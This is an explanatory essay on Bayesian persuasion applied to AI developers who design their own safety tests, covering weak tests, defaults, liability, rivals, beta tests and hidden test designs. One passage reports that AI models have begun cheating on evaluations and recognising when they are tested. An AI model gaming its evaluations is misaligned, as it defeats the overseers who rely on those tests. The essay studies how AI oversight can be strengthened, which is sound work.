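# Tests designed by the party being tested: what Bayesian persuasion predicts and how regulators can respond

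## The basic model: a test chosen by the party being tested

Bayesian persuasion is the part of economic theory that studies how one party can influence another's decision by choosing what the other will find out. The persuader picks a test, both sides see the result, and the other party then does whatever looks best given that result. The persuader doesn't pay the other party or lie to it. This can work even on someone who reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader is trying to do. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the general model. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, credit Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo with the first explicit treatment, which covered a special case. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, place the subject within a wider field that also covers communication in games.

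The model applies to any firm that needs someone's approval and designs the test on which that approval depends. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the example of a drug company choosing which animal tests to run first. A company that has trained a new AI model is in a similar position. It has to show a regulator, or its own board, that the AI model is safe enough to release, and its own staff decide which dangers to test for and how thoroughly. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and top leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

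After a run of hacking incidents involving AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that labs should not evaluate their own models, since the public learned of the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Outside testers exist, but some now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Even if a regulator made the decision, the developer could still run the tests, as applicants would under the approval scheme that *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes for the most advanced AI models.

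The applicant wants approval and designs the test, and the approver decides whether to grant approval. (Economists usually call them the "sender" and "receiver".) Before the test, the approver assigns a probability to the claim "this model is safe", called the prior. The test result updates the prior to a new probability, the posterior, and the approver says yes if the posterior reaches the approval threshold. If nobody runs a test, the default applies, which here means no release. An imperfect test can produce a false pass, where a dangerous model gets through, or a false fail, where a safe model doesn't. The detection rate is the chance that the test finds a danger that is really there, which equals one minus the false-pass rate. Informativeness is, roughly, how well the test separates safe models from dangerous ones.

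### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent, which is her approval threshold. Both know that 30 percent of such defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert witness), and the law requires him to report all the results.

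With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because the 30 percent probability of guilt is below the 50 percent she needs to convict. With a perfect investigation, she convicts exactly the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants. An honest prosecutor can get a higher conviction rate by choosing a different investigation.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, shows why with an example of ten defendants, three guilty and seven innocent, whom an investigation sorts into two bins, "convict" and "acquit". A perfect investigation puts only the three guilty defendants in the "convict" bin. Suppose the prosecutor instead picks a less accurate investigation that also puts one innocent defendant there. The judge cannot tell which of the four is innocent, but she knows that three of them, or 75 percent, are guilty, so she convicts all four. She still convicts everyone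 in the bin if it includes a second innocent defendant, when three in five are guilty, or a third, when exactly half are. With a fourth, only three in seven, about 43 percent, would be guilty, and she would acquit them all. The prosecutor therefore stops at three, and the judge convicts six of the ten defendants.

In terms of probabilities, the prosecutor's investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the judge's posterior after such a report:

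P(guilty | report of guilt) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The 0.6 in the denominator is the share of defendants who get a report of guilt, and the judge convicts all of them. The other 40 percent get a report of innocence, which is always true. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants without being deceived, since she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win.

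The investigation has two features that Kamenica and Gentzkow show to be general, apart from some odd cases. First, when the judge acquits, which is the verdict the prosecutor likes least, she is certain the defendant is innocent. If any guilty defendants were being acquitted, the prosecutor could move them into the "convict" group, which would add convictions and make the evidence for convicting that group stronger. Second, when the judge convicts, she is exactly 50 percent confident of guilt and so indifferent between the two verdicts. If she were more confident than that, the prosecutor could add more innocent defendants to the "convict" group and she would still convict.

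Very little depends on the judge convicting when she is exactly indifferent. In Dughmi and Xu's version, which starts from a prior of one third, the prosecutor claims guilt just under half the time when the defendant is innocent. The judge then slightly prefers to convict, and the prosecutor loses almost nothing. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) proved in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that in models with finitely many truths and actions, the designer's payoff is almost always the same however the approver breaks ties.

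### Posteriors must average to the prior

The only thing that stops the prosecutor from getting more than 60 percent of defendants convicted is that the judge's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her prior. If she expected the investigation to raise her probability of guilt on average, she would already have reason to raise it, and her prior would not be 30 percent. In the example, the posterior is 0 for 40 percent of defendants and 0.5 for the other 60 percent, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

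Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, so for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is a test that produces it. The probability of a given result in a given state equals the posterior for that state after that result, times the overall probability of the result, divided by the prior for that state. For a report of guilt about an innocent defendant, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before. A designer can therefore choose the posteriors first and work out the test afterward.

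A graph shows the prosecutor's best choice. The horizontal axis is the judge's probability of guilt, and the vertical axis is the prosecutor's payoff, which is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. A test that splits the prior into two posteriors earns the prosecutor a weighted average of the payoffs at those two points, which is the height of the straight line between them at the prior. The perfect investigation joins belief 0 (payoff 0) to belief 1 (payoff 1), and at the prior of 0.3 that line is 0.3 high. The prosecutor's best investigation joins belief 0 to belief 0.5, where the payoff is already 1, so the line is twice as steep and is 0.6 high at the prior. No line from belief 0 can be steeper, because the payoff is 0 at every belief below 0.5.

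Repeat this for every possible prior, and the best heights trace out the concave envelope of the payoff: the lowest curve that never falls below the payoff graph and never bends upward. In symbols,

V(μ₀) = max E[v(μ)], subject to E[μ] = μ₀

where μ₀ is the prior, μ the posterior, v(μ) the applicant's payoff when the approver holds that posterior, and E the average over the possible results. The applicant's best payoff is the best average it can reach with posteriors centred on the prior. In the courtroom V is 2μ₀ for priors up to 50 percent and 1 above that. The gap between V and v at the prior is what the right to design the test is worth. At a prior of 30 percent it is worth 60 convictions in a hundred. At 50 percent or more it is worth nothing, since the judge convicts without any investigation.

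The same reasoning applies to any threshold. If the approver says yes only when the posterior is at least t, and the prior μ₀ is lower than t, the highest possible chance of approval is μ₀/t. An approver who starts out 30 percent confident that an AI model is safe, and requires 90 percent confidence, would approve at most one model in three. At that maximum, about 33 of every hundred models would pass, and 30 of those would be safe.

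### What the approver gets out of it

The numbers from the courtroom example also work for a release decision, with "safe" in place of "guilty" and "release" in place of "convict". Of 100 models, 30 are safe, and the approver releases a model if the posterior probability that it is safe is at least 50 percent.

| Test | Models released | False passes | False fails | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
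| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The applicant's best test | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The approver's beliefs are correct on average. Half of the models to which it assigns a 50 percent posterior of being safe are safe, and none of those to which it assigns a posterior of zero are. Yet it makes exactly as many correct decisions as it would by refusing every model without a test, because the applicant's test replaces 30 false fails with 30 false passes. An approver who minds a false pass more than a false fail should not accept that trade and should set a higher threshold. Even then, by its own weighting of the two errors, it ends up exactly as well off as with no test.

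The approver gains nothing from this test because information helps a decision-maker only when it leads to a better choice than the one it would have made anyway. After a fail, the approver refuses, as it would have done without the test. After a pass, approving and refusing are equally good for it, because the applicant designed the test that way. Competition can reverse this. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) models several designers who commit to tests and a receiver who chooses which designer to deal with. If the designers are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, the receiver gets the whole benefit of the information. A buyer comparing vendors may be in that position, but a regulator reviewing a single developer's application is not.

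An approver who is undecided between approving and rejecting can benefit from any extra evidence, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out about the judge, but the gain disappears if the applicant anticipates that evidence. Suppose the approver has its own check that catches one in five dangerous models and never flags a safe one. Applied to the 60 models that passed, it catches 6 of the 30 dangerous ones, raising correct decisions from 70 to 76. If the applicant knows about the check beforehand, it will loosen its own test until 37.5 dangerous models pass for every 100 models tested. The check then removes 7.5 of them and leaves 30, so the approver again makes only 70 correct decisions.

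### More and less informative tests

The applicant's best test carries information, because it changes the approver's beliefs, but it is still of no use to the approver. Informativeness therefore needs a definition that doesn't depend on usefulness for one decision. The standard definition goes back to the statistician David Blackwell in the early 1950s. One test is more informative than another if blurring the first produces the second. Blurring means randomly relabelling the results by a fixed rule that depends on the result but not on the truth. The prosecutor's investigation is a blurred version of the perfect one, because changing the perfect investigation's "innocent" reports to "guilty" with probability 3/7 produces the prosecutor's results.

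Blackwell proved that this definition is equivalent to two others, both of which Liang sets out. Under one, the more informative test is at least as useful to every decision-maker, whatever the decision and the prior. Under the other, it spreads the posteriors more widely around the same average. A more informative test may still be no more useful for a particular decision. In Liang's example, a test is right three times in four and the prior is 50 percent. Two independent runs are more informative than one, since ignoring the second leaves the result of the first. But someone who only has to guess the truth does no better with two. If the runs agree, the guess is the same as after one run, and if they disagree, either guess has a 50 percent chance of being right. With one run or two, the guesser is right 75 percent of the time overall.

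Blackwell's order, which *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls "quite demanding", cannot rank many pairs of tests. For example, one test might pass every safe model and 3/7 of the dangerous ones, while another fails every dangerous model and half of the safe ones. Failing the first test proves that a model is dangerous, and passing the second proves that it is safe. Adding noise to the results of either test cannot reproduce the other, so which one an approver should prefer depends on whether approving a dangerous model or rejecting a safe one is worse for it. A rule requiring applicants to use the more informative test would often not settle which test to use.

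### What the model assumes

The model's results depend mainly on four assumptions. The applicant and approver share a prior, both know the design of the test, the applicant cannot hide or alter the result, and the approver reasons by Bayes' rule.

The assumption of a shared prior is easy to doubt. A developer that has worked with its model for months may be sure it is safe while a regulator does not know. Alonso and Câmara analyze persuasion between parties with different priors. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an experienced judge knows the rate of guilt but a new prosecutor does not. A cautious prosecutor designs the investigation for the lowest rate of guilt consistent with his data.

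Making the design public matters more, and it favours the applicant. Dughmi and Xu point out that a prosecutor who always claimed guilt would achieve nothing, because a judge who knew the policy would ignore the claim. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) covers the same courtroom when the prosecutor cannot commit to an investigation and can only talk. The judge ignores him and acquits everyone. Publicly committing to an investigation therefore raises the prosecutor's convictions from none to 60 in a hundred. Approvers can also learn a design by watching results over many rounds, as in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), but if the design stays hidden, the approver should read every result differently.

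Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome stays the same even if the applicant can withhold some or all of its results, provided that the approver knows which test the applicant ran and can verify whatever it does disclose. They think this is a fair approximation in several real settings. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies must submit trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration before they gather data. The prosecutor in their example also has no reason to investigate further after the first result, because a report of innocence proves the defendant innocent and a report of guilt already secures a conviction. This argument does not cover an applicant who secretly repeats the whole test until it gives the desired result. If the applicant has less power to commit than the model assumes, the result still sets an upper limit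 on its payoff, because no other form of communication between the same two parties leaves the applicant better off.

Two further assumptions are questionable for AI. Kamenica and Gentzkow let the designer choose a test of any precision up to a perfect one, and they defend this by defining the truth as whatever the most informative available test would show. This causes no problem in the mathematics, but for an AI developer it means that "safe" may amount to "the best test we have would find nothing", which is a weaker claim than the public is likely to hear. The model also assumes that the thing being tested does not react to the test. That is true of a defendant's guilt, but Axios reports that AI models have begun to cheat more on evaluations and to learn when they are being evaluated. There is little formal work on this. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) models the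 AI itself as the persuader, choosing what to tell its user, and leaves out the developer. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for much more game theory about AI evaluations, borrowing from the economics of testing. For now, predictions about developers mostly come from general models like the prosecutor example.

A smaller gap in the basic model is its assumption that the designer knows exactly what the approver wants. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) relaxes this assumption. A prosecutor facing an unfamiliar judge would have good reason to make the evidence for guilt somewhat stronger than the minimum he thinks the judge requires.

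An approver who reasons by Bayes' rule may gain nothing from the applicant's test, but on average it never ends up worse off than if it had ignored the test, because ignoring it is always an option. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that if persuasion systematically harms the people being persuaded, those people are probably not reasoning the way the model assumes.

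## Predicting whether a developer will choose a weak test, a strong test or none

Predicting which test an AI developer will choose requires three facts: the default, meaning what happens to a model that nobody tests; the approval threshold; and what the developer earns at each level of confidence the approver could end up with. In the basic model, where tests are free and the approver sees both the design and the result, these facts determine the choice. Complications such as liability or rivals mostly affect the choice by changing what the developer earns.

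### A worked example

Suppose an approver thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a new AI model is safe. To the approver, releasing a safe model is worth 1, releasing a dangerous one is worth −9, and refusing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the model is safe, release is worth p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only above p = 0.9, so the approval threshold is 90 percent. In general, the threshold is the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from releasing a safe one. The developer gets 1 from any release and 0 from a refusal. Without a test, the approver refuses.

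As in the courtroom, the best test for the developer passes every safe model and the largest share x of dangerous ones that still leaves the approver at its threshold after a pass:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3x) = 0.9, so x = 7/27, or about 26 percent.

Out of 100 such models, the 70 safe ones pass and so do about 8 of the 30 dangerous ones. The chance of approval is 78 percent, compared with 70 percent under a perfect test. The approver gains 70 from the safe models and loses 9 × 7.8 ≈ 70 on the dangerous ones, so its expected gain is zero, compared with 70 under a perfect test.

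A weak test is best for the developer here because its payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a single level of the approver's confidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a perfect test is best if the payoff rises ever more steeply with that confidence, and that having no test is best if it rises ever more slowly. For example, a developer that earns the square of the approver's probability that the model is safe gets 0.49 without a test and an average of 0.7 with a perfect one. A developer that earns the square root gets 0.84 without a test, and its average with a perfect test is again 0.7.

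### What happens without a test

If the prior probability that a model is safe is 95 percent and release is the default, the developer prefers no test, because it is already sure of release and a test could only put that at risk. The approver has no reason to object, since release is worth 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 to it. It would still prefer a perfect test, which would stop the five dangerous models in every hundred and raise its average gain from 0.5 to 0.95 per model.

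In the basic model, the default is what the approver would choose based on its prior. Laws can set the default differently, for example by letting a regulator block a product only when it has proof of danger. The table shows the consequences for 100 models.

| Prior that the model is safe | If nobody tests | Developer's choice | Releases | Approver's gain | Gain under a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
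| 0.7 | No release | Test that passes 26% of dangerous models | 78 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.7 | Release | No test | 100 | −200 | 70 |
| 0.95 | Release | No test | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.95 | No release until the developer runs some test | Test that every model passes | 100 | 50 | 95 |

The default matters most when the approver has doubts. At a prior of 70 percent, changing the default from "no release" to "release" leaves the approver 200 worse off. At 95 percent, requiring the developer to run some test achieves nothing, because the developer can choose a test that every model passes, and only a rule about the quality of the test would help.

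A default of release also removes a safeguard against secrecy. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies an applicant that cannot bind itself to a test in advance. It finds that the outcome of the basic model can still occur, but only if disclosing nothing leads to the decision the applicant likes least. Under a default of release, disclosing nothing leads to the decision the applicant likes best.

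The threat of a ban can motivate testing, but high fines can cancel the effect. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can spend some of its resources investigating whether its product does harm, though this lowers the product's chance of success. The regulator can act only after the product reaches the market. It can fine the firm once the harm is known, and it may be able to ban a product whose harm is unknown. If the regulator allows such products, an investigation can only bring the firm a fine, so the firm doesn't investigate. If the regulator bans them, the firm has a reason to investigate, because it may then face a fine instead of a ban. The firm loses that reason if the fine takes all the profit.

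They find that the combination of fines, bans and investigation budgets that makes the regulator act efficiently leaves the firm with no incentive to investigate. To get firms to do some of the investigating, the rules have to push the regulator away from its best decisions, for instance by letting it ban a product without proof when the expected harm is small, or by limiting fines when the expected harm is large.

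### Developers that share the harm or use the result

Suppose the developer still earns 1 from any release, but a liability rule makes it lose c if the released model turns out to be dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model is then worth 1 − c to the developer. If c is below 1, it wants to get as many dangerous models through as it can, so it picks the same 26 percent test as before. If c is above 1, it wants to stop them all, and a free perfect test becomes its best choice under either default.

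Real tests cost money and delay the release, so the developer's choice also depends on how likely it thinks the model is to be dangerous. Suppose release is allowed by default and c is 3. Each dangerous model that a perfect test catches then saves the developer 2. The test is worth 0.1 to a developer that thinks there is a 5 percent chance of danger, and 0.02 to one that thinks the chance is 1 percent. At a price of 0.05, the first developer buys the test and the second doesn't.

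Liability brings the developer's interests closer to the approver's, but that doesn't always produce better information. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer alignment can reduce how much the test's designer reveals.

Developers also test for their own benefit, since a thorough test can find a flaw while there is still time to repair the model or drop it. This gives them a reason to run a strong test, but not to show it to the approver. A developer that can keep its results private may do best by testing thoroughly in-house and then running the 26 percent test in public. Requiring developers to hand over every result would prevent this, but it might also discourage thorough in-house testing.

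### Developers that know their model is safe

A developer that has tested in private knows more than the approver, and its choice of public test can reveal what it knows. In a simple example, two kinds of developer are equally common. One has private evidence that its model is 95 percent likely to be safe, and the other has evidence that its model is 45 percent likely to be safe. The approver can't tell them apart, so its prior is 70 percent. Replacing a weak test that passes 26 percent of dangerous models with a perfect one lowers the confident developer's chance of approval by about 1 percentage point. It lowers the doubtful developer's chance by about 14 points, because that developer's model is much more likely to be dangerous and pass the weak test. Developers with good news lose little by choosing a strict test, so choosing one can be a way to show that news.

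In *Bayesian signaling*, Hedlund (2014) studies a developer that has private information and whose payoff keeps rising with the approver's confidence. He rules out outcomes that depend on the approver drawing implausible conclusions from an unexpected choice of test. In every remaining outcome, either the choice of test reveals the developer's private information or the test itself reveals the truth. This holds even for developers that would have run no test if they had known no more than the approver. The published version, *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender* (Hedlund 2017), finds the same two kinds of outcome under a different rule for excluding implausible beliefs.

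A developer with good news would sometimes like to tell the approver what it knows before choosing a test. The approver does better by refusing to listen, because listening would remove the developer's reason to run a strict test. Only a developer with bad news ever picks an uninformative test, so the approver should take the absence of an informative test as a bad sign, though failing a strict test is a worse one.

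*Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) has a similar result for applicants with many possible levels of private information. All applicants except those with the worst news choose a more informative test than they would if the approver shared their information. They do this to deter applicants with worse news from copying them.

Two conditions limit how far Hedlund's argument applies to AI. It relies on a perfect test being available, because a developer that could always run one has a guaranteed minimum payoff, and no such test exists for most of the dangers that AI developers look for. The developer must also benefit from extra confidence in its model, which a yes-or-no decision doesn't reward. In the example, the confident developer already expects approval 96 percent of the time with the weak test. To stand out, it would need a test that passes no more than about 9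 percent of dangerous models, since the doubtful developer would copy anything looser. That would reduce its own chance of approval to about 95.5 percent, so it does slightly better by choosing the same test as the doubtful developer. Hedlund notes that earlier work by Eduardo Perez-Richet on an applicant facing a single threshold also concentrates on outcomes where every applicant chooses the same test. A developer has more reason to prove itself to investors or customers, who may pay more as their confidence rises, than to a regulator who only says yes or no.

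### Rivals who can also produce evidence

Suppose a rival wants the approver to refuse the model and can run its own test after the developer's. The developer's 26 percent test leaves the approver exactly 90 percent confident after a pass, so the rival only has to lower that confidence slightly. It can design a test that nearly always leaves the approver just under 90 percent confident and occasionally leaves the approver certain that the model is safe, so the approver refuses almost every time.

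A stronger test protects the developer from the rival. If a pass leaves the approver at some higher probability p, the rival's best check still leaves a (p − 0.9)/0.1 chance of approval. For a test that leaves the approver at 95 percent, that chance is one half, and the developer gets about 37 releases per hundred models. The developer's best response to a determined opponent is a perfect test, which gets it 70 releases because the rival has nothing left to reveal.

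*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves that, under mild technical conditions, persuaders whose interests are directly opposed fully reveal the truth in every equilibrium, however many of them there are. *Competition in Persuasion* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which two persuaders together revealed more than a single one did, though not everything, and the person deciding earned more as a result.

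Other AI developers are better described as competitors for customers than as opponents of this kind. They may all gain if the approver accepts weak evidence, and a rival without access to a model can't test it properly. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models firms that compete for one buyer by revealing information about their own proposals. Each firm reveals more as the number of firms grows, and in the limit each reveals everything.

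Costs can reverse the effect. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study parties that may already hold evidence and decide whether to disclose it. If neither disclosing nor hiding is costly, each party discloses exactly as much as it would alone. If hiding is costly, each discloses more when the others do. Their example of a hiding cost is the $70 million fine that the US highway safety regulator imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. If disclosing is costly, each party discloses less when the others disclose more, and adding another informant, even one with the opposite bias, can leave the decision-maker worse off.

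Rivalry also affects how much firms spend on looking for harm. In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, firms race for a market that only one of them can win. Each investigates harm less than a monopolist would, because it could use those resources to improve its chance of winning. Their combined effort can still be higher because several firms are looking, but this depends on how much luck decides the winner. If luck largely decides it, being careful does little to reduce a firm's chance of winning. When the strongest product reliably wins, firms leave finding harm mostly to the regulator. The higher combined effort is useful only if a harm found in one firm's product is evidence about the others.

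### Customers and regulators reading the same result

An AI developer usually has more than one audience. Customers want evidence that a model is capable, but for some abilities, such as finding flaws in software, the same evidence may worry a safety regulator.

Suppose the 30 percent of models that are dangerous are exactly the highly capable ones. The regulator demands expensive safeguards, rather than refusing the model, whenever it thinks the chance of high capability is above 10 percent. Customers pay a premium if they are at least 90 percent sure that the model is highly capable. Everyone sees the same test.

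If the safeguards cost more than the premium brings in, the developer's best test understates capability, labeling 22 models in a hundred as highly capable when 30 are. If the premium brings in more, the best test overstates capability, labeling 33 in a hundred as highly capable, including 3 that aren't. In both cases the developer doesn't lie, and customers and regulators know how the test works. The developer's choice depends only on whether customers or regulators affect its profits more.

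If customers instead pay in proportion to their confidence, the choice of test doesn't change the developer's expected revenue from them, because no test can change their confidence on average. Only the regulator's threshold then affects the choice, and the developer understates.

The problem gets worse if the developer can run separate tests for the two audiences, because it would then overstate the model's capabilities to customers and understate them to the regulator. Understating takes little effort, since it only requires weak elicitation, or not trying very hard to draw out what the model can do. A regulator can look for this by comparing the safety tests with the results the developer advertises. These predictions follow from the general theory of persuasion, and whether AI developers behave this way is an empirical question.

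### Developers more optimistic than society

A developer may also run the wrong test because it believes its product is safe. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model such a developer in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They study beta tests, in which the developer releases the product to a limited number of users to see what harm follows.

The model has two periods. In the first, the developer chooses how many people to sell to. In the second, it either sells to everyone or withdraws the product. Some of the harm falls on people who don't use the product, and this harm grows with the number of users. The developer bears only a small part of it, ranging from none when the parameter χ is 0 to as much as a single household suffers when χ is 1. Society counts the harm to all N households. The developer also expects less harm than society does, and neither side changes its mind just because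 the other disagrees.

If the developer's expected share of the harm is smaller than what it earns per user, it sells to everyone at once. Otherwise it runs a beta test. A test on μ₁ people produces information with probability (μ₁/κ)^α, where κ is the number of people needed to be certain of learning something and α is a number between 0 and 1. The best size for the test is

μ₁ = κ × min{ (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1 }

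where Λ is the ratio of the expected future gain from the information to the immediate cost of exposing one more user. The developer's Λ is higher than society's, because it ignores most of the harm to other people and expects less harm to begin with.

For example, suppose α is one half and κ is a tenth of the population. If society's Λ is 0.1, society would test on 2.5 percent of the population, with a 50 percent chance of learning something. If the developer's Λ is 0.16, the developer tests on 6.4 percent, with an 80 percent chance. The developer's test is too informative because it exposes too many people in order to learn. The developer also skips testing in cases where society would want a small trial first, and after a test it releases some products that society would withdraw.

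Economists' usual remedy for harm to third parties is a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax on actual damage works perfectly if the developer and regulator hold the same beliefs, since the developer then faces the full social cost. But an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much, so it releases too readily. A developer that is certain there will be no harm ignores the tax altogether.

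The regulator could instead charge developers for the harm that the regulator itself expects. But the right charge is higher for an optimistic developer than for a pessimistic one, whose own fears already restrain it. The regulator can't observe developers' beliefs, and if it asks, every developer has a reason to claim pessimism so that it pays less. A single tax rate can still lead developers to make the right second-period decision, by taking all the revenue from products that should be withdrawn. But it can make the first-period test the right size only on average.

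The proposed solution has two stages. The regulator first decides between immediate full release and a beta test with a maximum number of users. After the test, it either allows full release or orders a withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model, from the most to the least optimistic, wants to sell to at least as many people as the limit allows. They all therefore sell up to the limit, which produces the test that is best for society.

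If developers can't pay more than their revenue, taxes on actual damage fail even when everyone agrees about the risks, but the two-stage policy still works. If users fail to notice that a product is harming them, developers can charge more, and the gap between what developers choose and what is best for society widens, but the same policy solves the problem. The policy does require that a release can be reversed. If it can't, the regulator allows products whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbids the rest.

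Guerreiro and colleagues compare their solution to the regulatory sandboxes in the European Union's AI Act, where firms try out products under supervision before full release. The United States relies more on liability after harm occurs, which makes more sense if developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two sides don't disagree much. The paper also points to Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026, as the kind of voluntary beta test that its model predicts. The example fits, although a company could restrict a release for other reasons, such as protecting its reputation.

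The model's weakest assumption is that a beta test produces an honest public signal and the developer controls only the number of users. A real developer may also choose who the users are and what data to collect from them, so it can design the beta test as the prosecutor designs his investigation. The model also leaves out red-teaming, in which experts probe a product for dangers before any release. Red-teaming doesn't expose the public to the product, so the model's main reason for keeping tests small doesn't apply.

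### When the two sides start from different priors

In the basic persuasion model, both sides have the same prior. Guerreiro and colleagues instead assume that developers are more optimistic than society. They don't measure developers' optimism, but they cite wide disagreement among prominent AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such fears as overblown. This disagreement doesn't show that developers as a group are more optimistic than society, but the assumption is plausible for a company that has decided to build the technology.

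Suppose the approver in the example is initially 70 percent confident that the model is safe, the developer is 95 percent confident, and neither changes the other's mind by talking. The developer's best test still passes every safe model and 26 percent of dangerous ones, because the approver's beliefs limit how many dangerous models the test can pass. But the developer now expects a 96 percent chance of approval, while the approver expects 78 percent. The developer therefore thinks the weak test raises its chance of approval by only about 1 percentage point compared with a perfect test. A small advantage from a stronger test, such as a better reputation, would be enough to make it switch.

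Kartik, Lee and Suen prove a general result behind this. When two people have different priors but agree on how a test works, each expects a more informative test to bring the other closer to their own view. The optimistic developer expects the approver's confidence to rise from 70 percent to an average of 87 percent after the weak test, or 95 percent after a perfect one. The approver expects the developer's confidence to fall from 95 percent to an average of 77 percent after the weak test, or 70 percent after a perfect one. Both can therefore welcome the same strict test, although the result will disappoint at least one of them. If the approver is more optimistic than the developer, the developer loses this motive for testing. It then gains nothing from any test if its payoff rises with the approver's confidence at a steady or slowing rate. Kartik and colleagues show this for a setting that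 allows more than two possible truths, provided the available tests rank them in a consistent order. Alonso and Câmara find that without such restrictions, different priors can make persuasion worthwhile for almost every pair of beliefs, even where it would be worthless under a shared prior.

The effect of optimism depends on the default. If release requires approval, an optimistic developer sees little to lose from a strong test. If release is allowed unless someone proves danger, it sees any test as a waste of money, as the developer that put the chance of danger at 1 percent did. When approval is required, the shared-prior model correctly predicts the design of the test but gives a wrong estimate of how easily the developer could be persuaded to run a better one.

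A developer may volunteer for a strict test because it has private evidence that its product is good. In that case the approver should become more confident in the product, as in Hedlund's model. But the developer may instead be confident by temperament, or because it has spent years and a great deal of money on the product, and then volunteering shows only that it expects to pass. The approver usually won't know which is true, so it should wait for the result.

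## Reading a result when the design of the test is hidden

How much an approver can learn from a result depends on whether it knows which test produced the result. The developer in the earlier examples published its test design, so the approver could work out how many dangerous models would pass. A developer might instead announce only that its model passed.

### When outsiders see only "pass"

Suppose again that the approver is 70 percent confident that a model is safe and must be 90 percent confident to approve it. When the approver can see the test's design, the developer's best test passes 26 percent of dangerous models, and the developer gets to release 78 out of 100 models.

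Suppose the approver sees only the word "pass". The developer is in the same position as the prosecutor who couldn't commit to an investigation. Whatever test the approver expected, the developer would secretly switch to one that every model passes. The approver therefore ignores the result and refuses every model, which keeps the 70 safe ones off the market along with the 30 dangerous ones.

The developer bears this loss, because the approver's expected gain is zero now, as it was under the 26 percent test. A developer that needs approval would therefore pay up to 78 percent of what a release is worth to have someone verify the design. A developer whose model the approver would release anyway has no reason to pay for this.

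The verification doesn't have to be perfect. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) model an applicant that announces a test but keeps to it only with some probability. Otherwise, it learns the truth and privately changes its report. A developer that changes its report passes every dangerous model. The approver tolerates false passes for at most 26 percent of dangerous models, so it approves nothing from a developer it expects to cheat more often than that. A developer that cheats less often can compensate by announcing a stricter test. If it cheats 20 percent of the time, its announced test can pass only about 7 percent of dangerous models. The overall false-pass rate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.07, or about 26 percent, and the developer still gets 78 releases.

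### The minimum principle

If a developer can report a "pass" without revealing how the test was designed, it gains nothing from designing a good test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies applicants who must reveal the test whenever they reveal its result, but can hide both if they don't like the result.

In one model, a seller owns an asset whose quality neither the seller nor the buyers know. The seller privately picks one of the available tests and sees the outcome. Every test has some chance of a null result, which leaves the seller with nothing verifiable to show, perhaps because the test wasn't finished in time. The seller either discloses the result or claims a null result, which buyers can't check. Competing buyers then pay the asset's expected value given what they have seen. For example, a doctoral student may submit a paper to a journal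 before looking for a job. The student will mention an invitation to revise and keep quiet about a rejection. An employer who hears nothing can't tell whether the student submitted a paper.

If null results never happened, a seller with the best possible result would disclose it, so buyers would assume that a silent seller had something worse. A seller with the next-best result would then disclose it too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. Null results stop it partway, because a silent seller may have had a test that didn't work.

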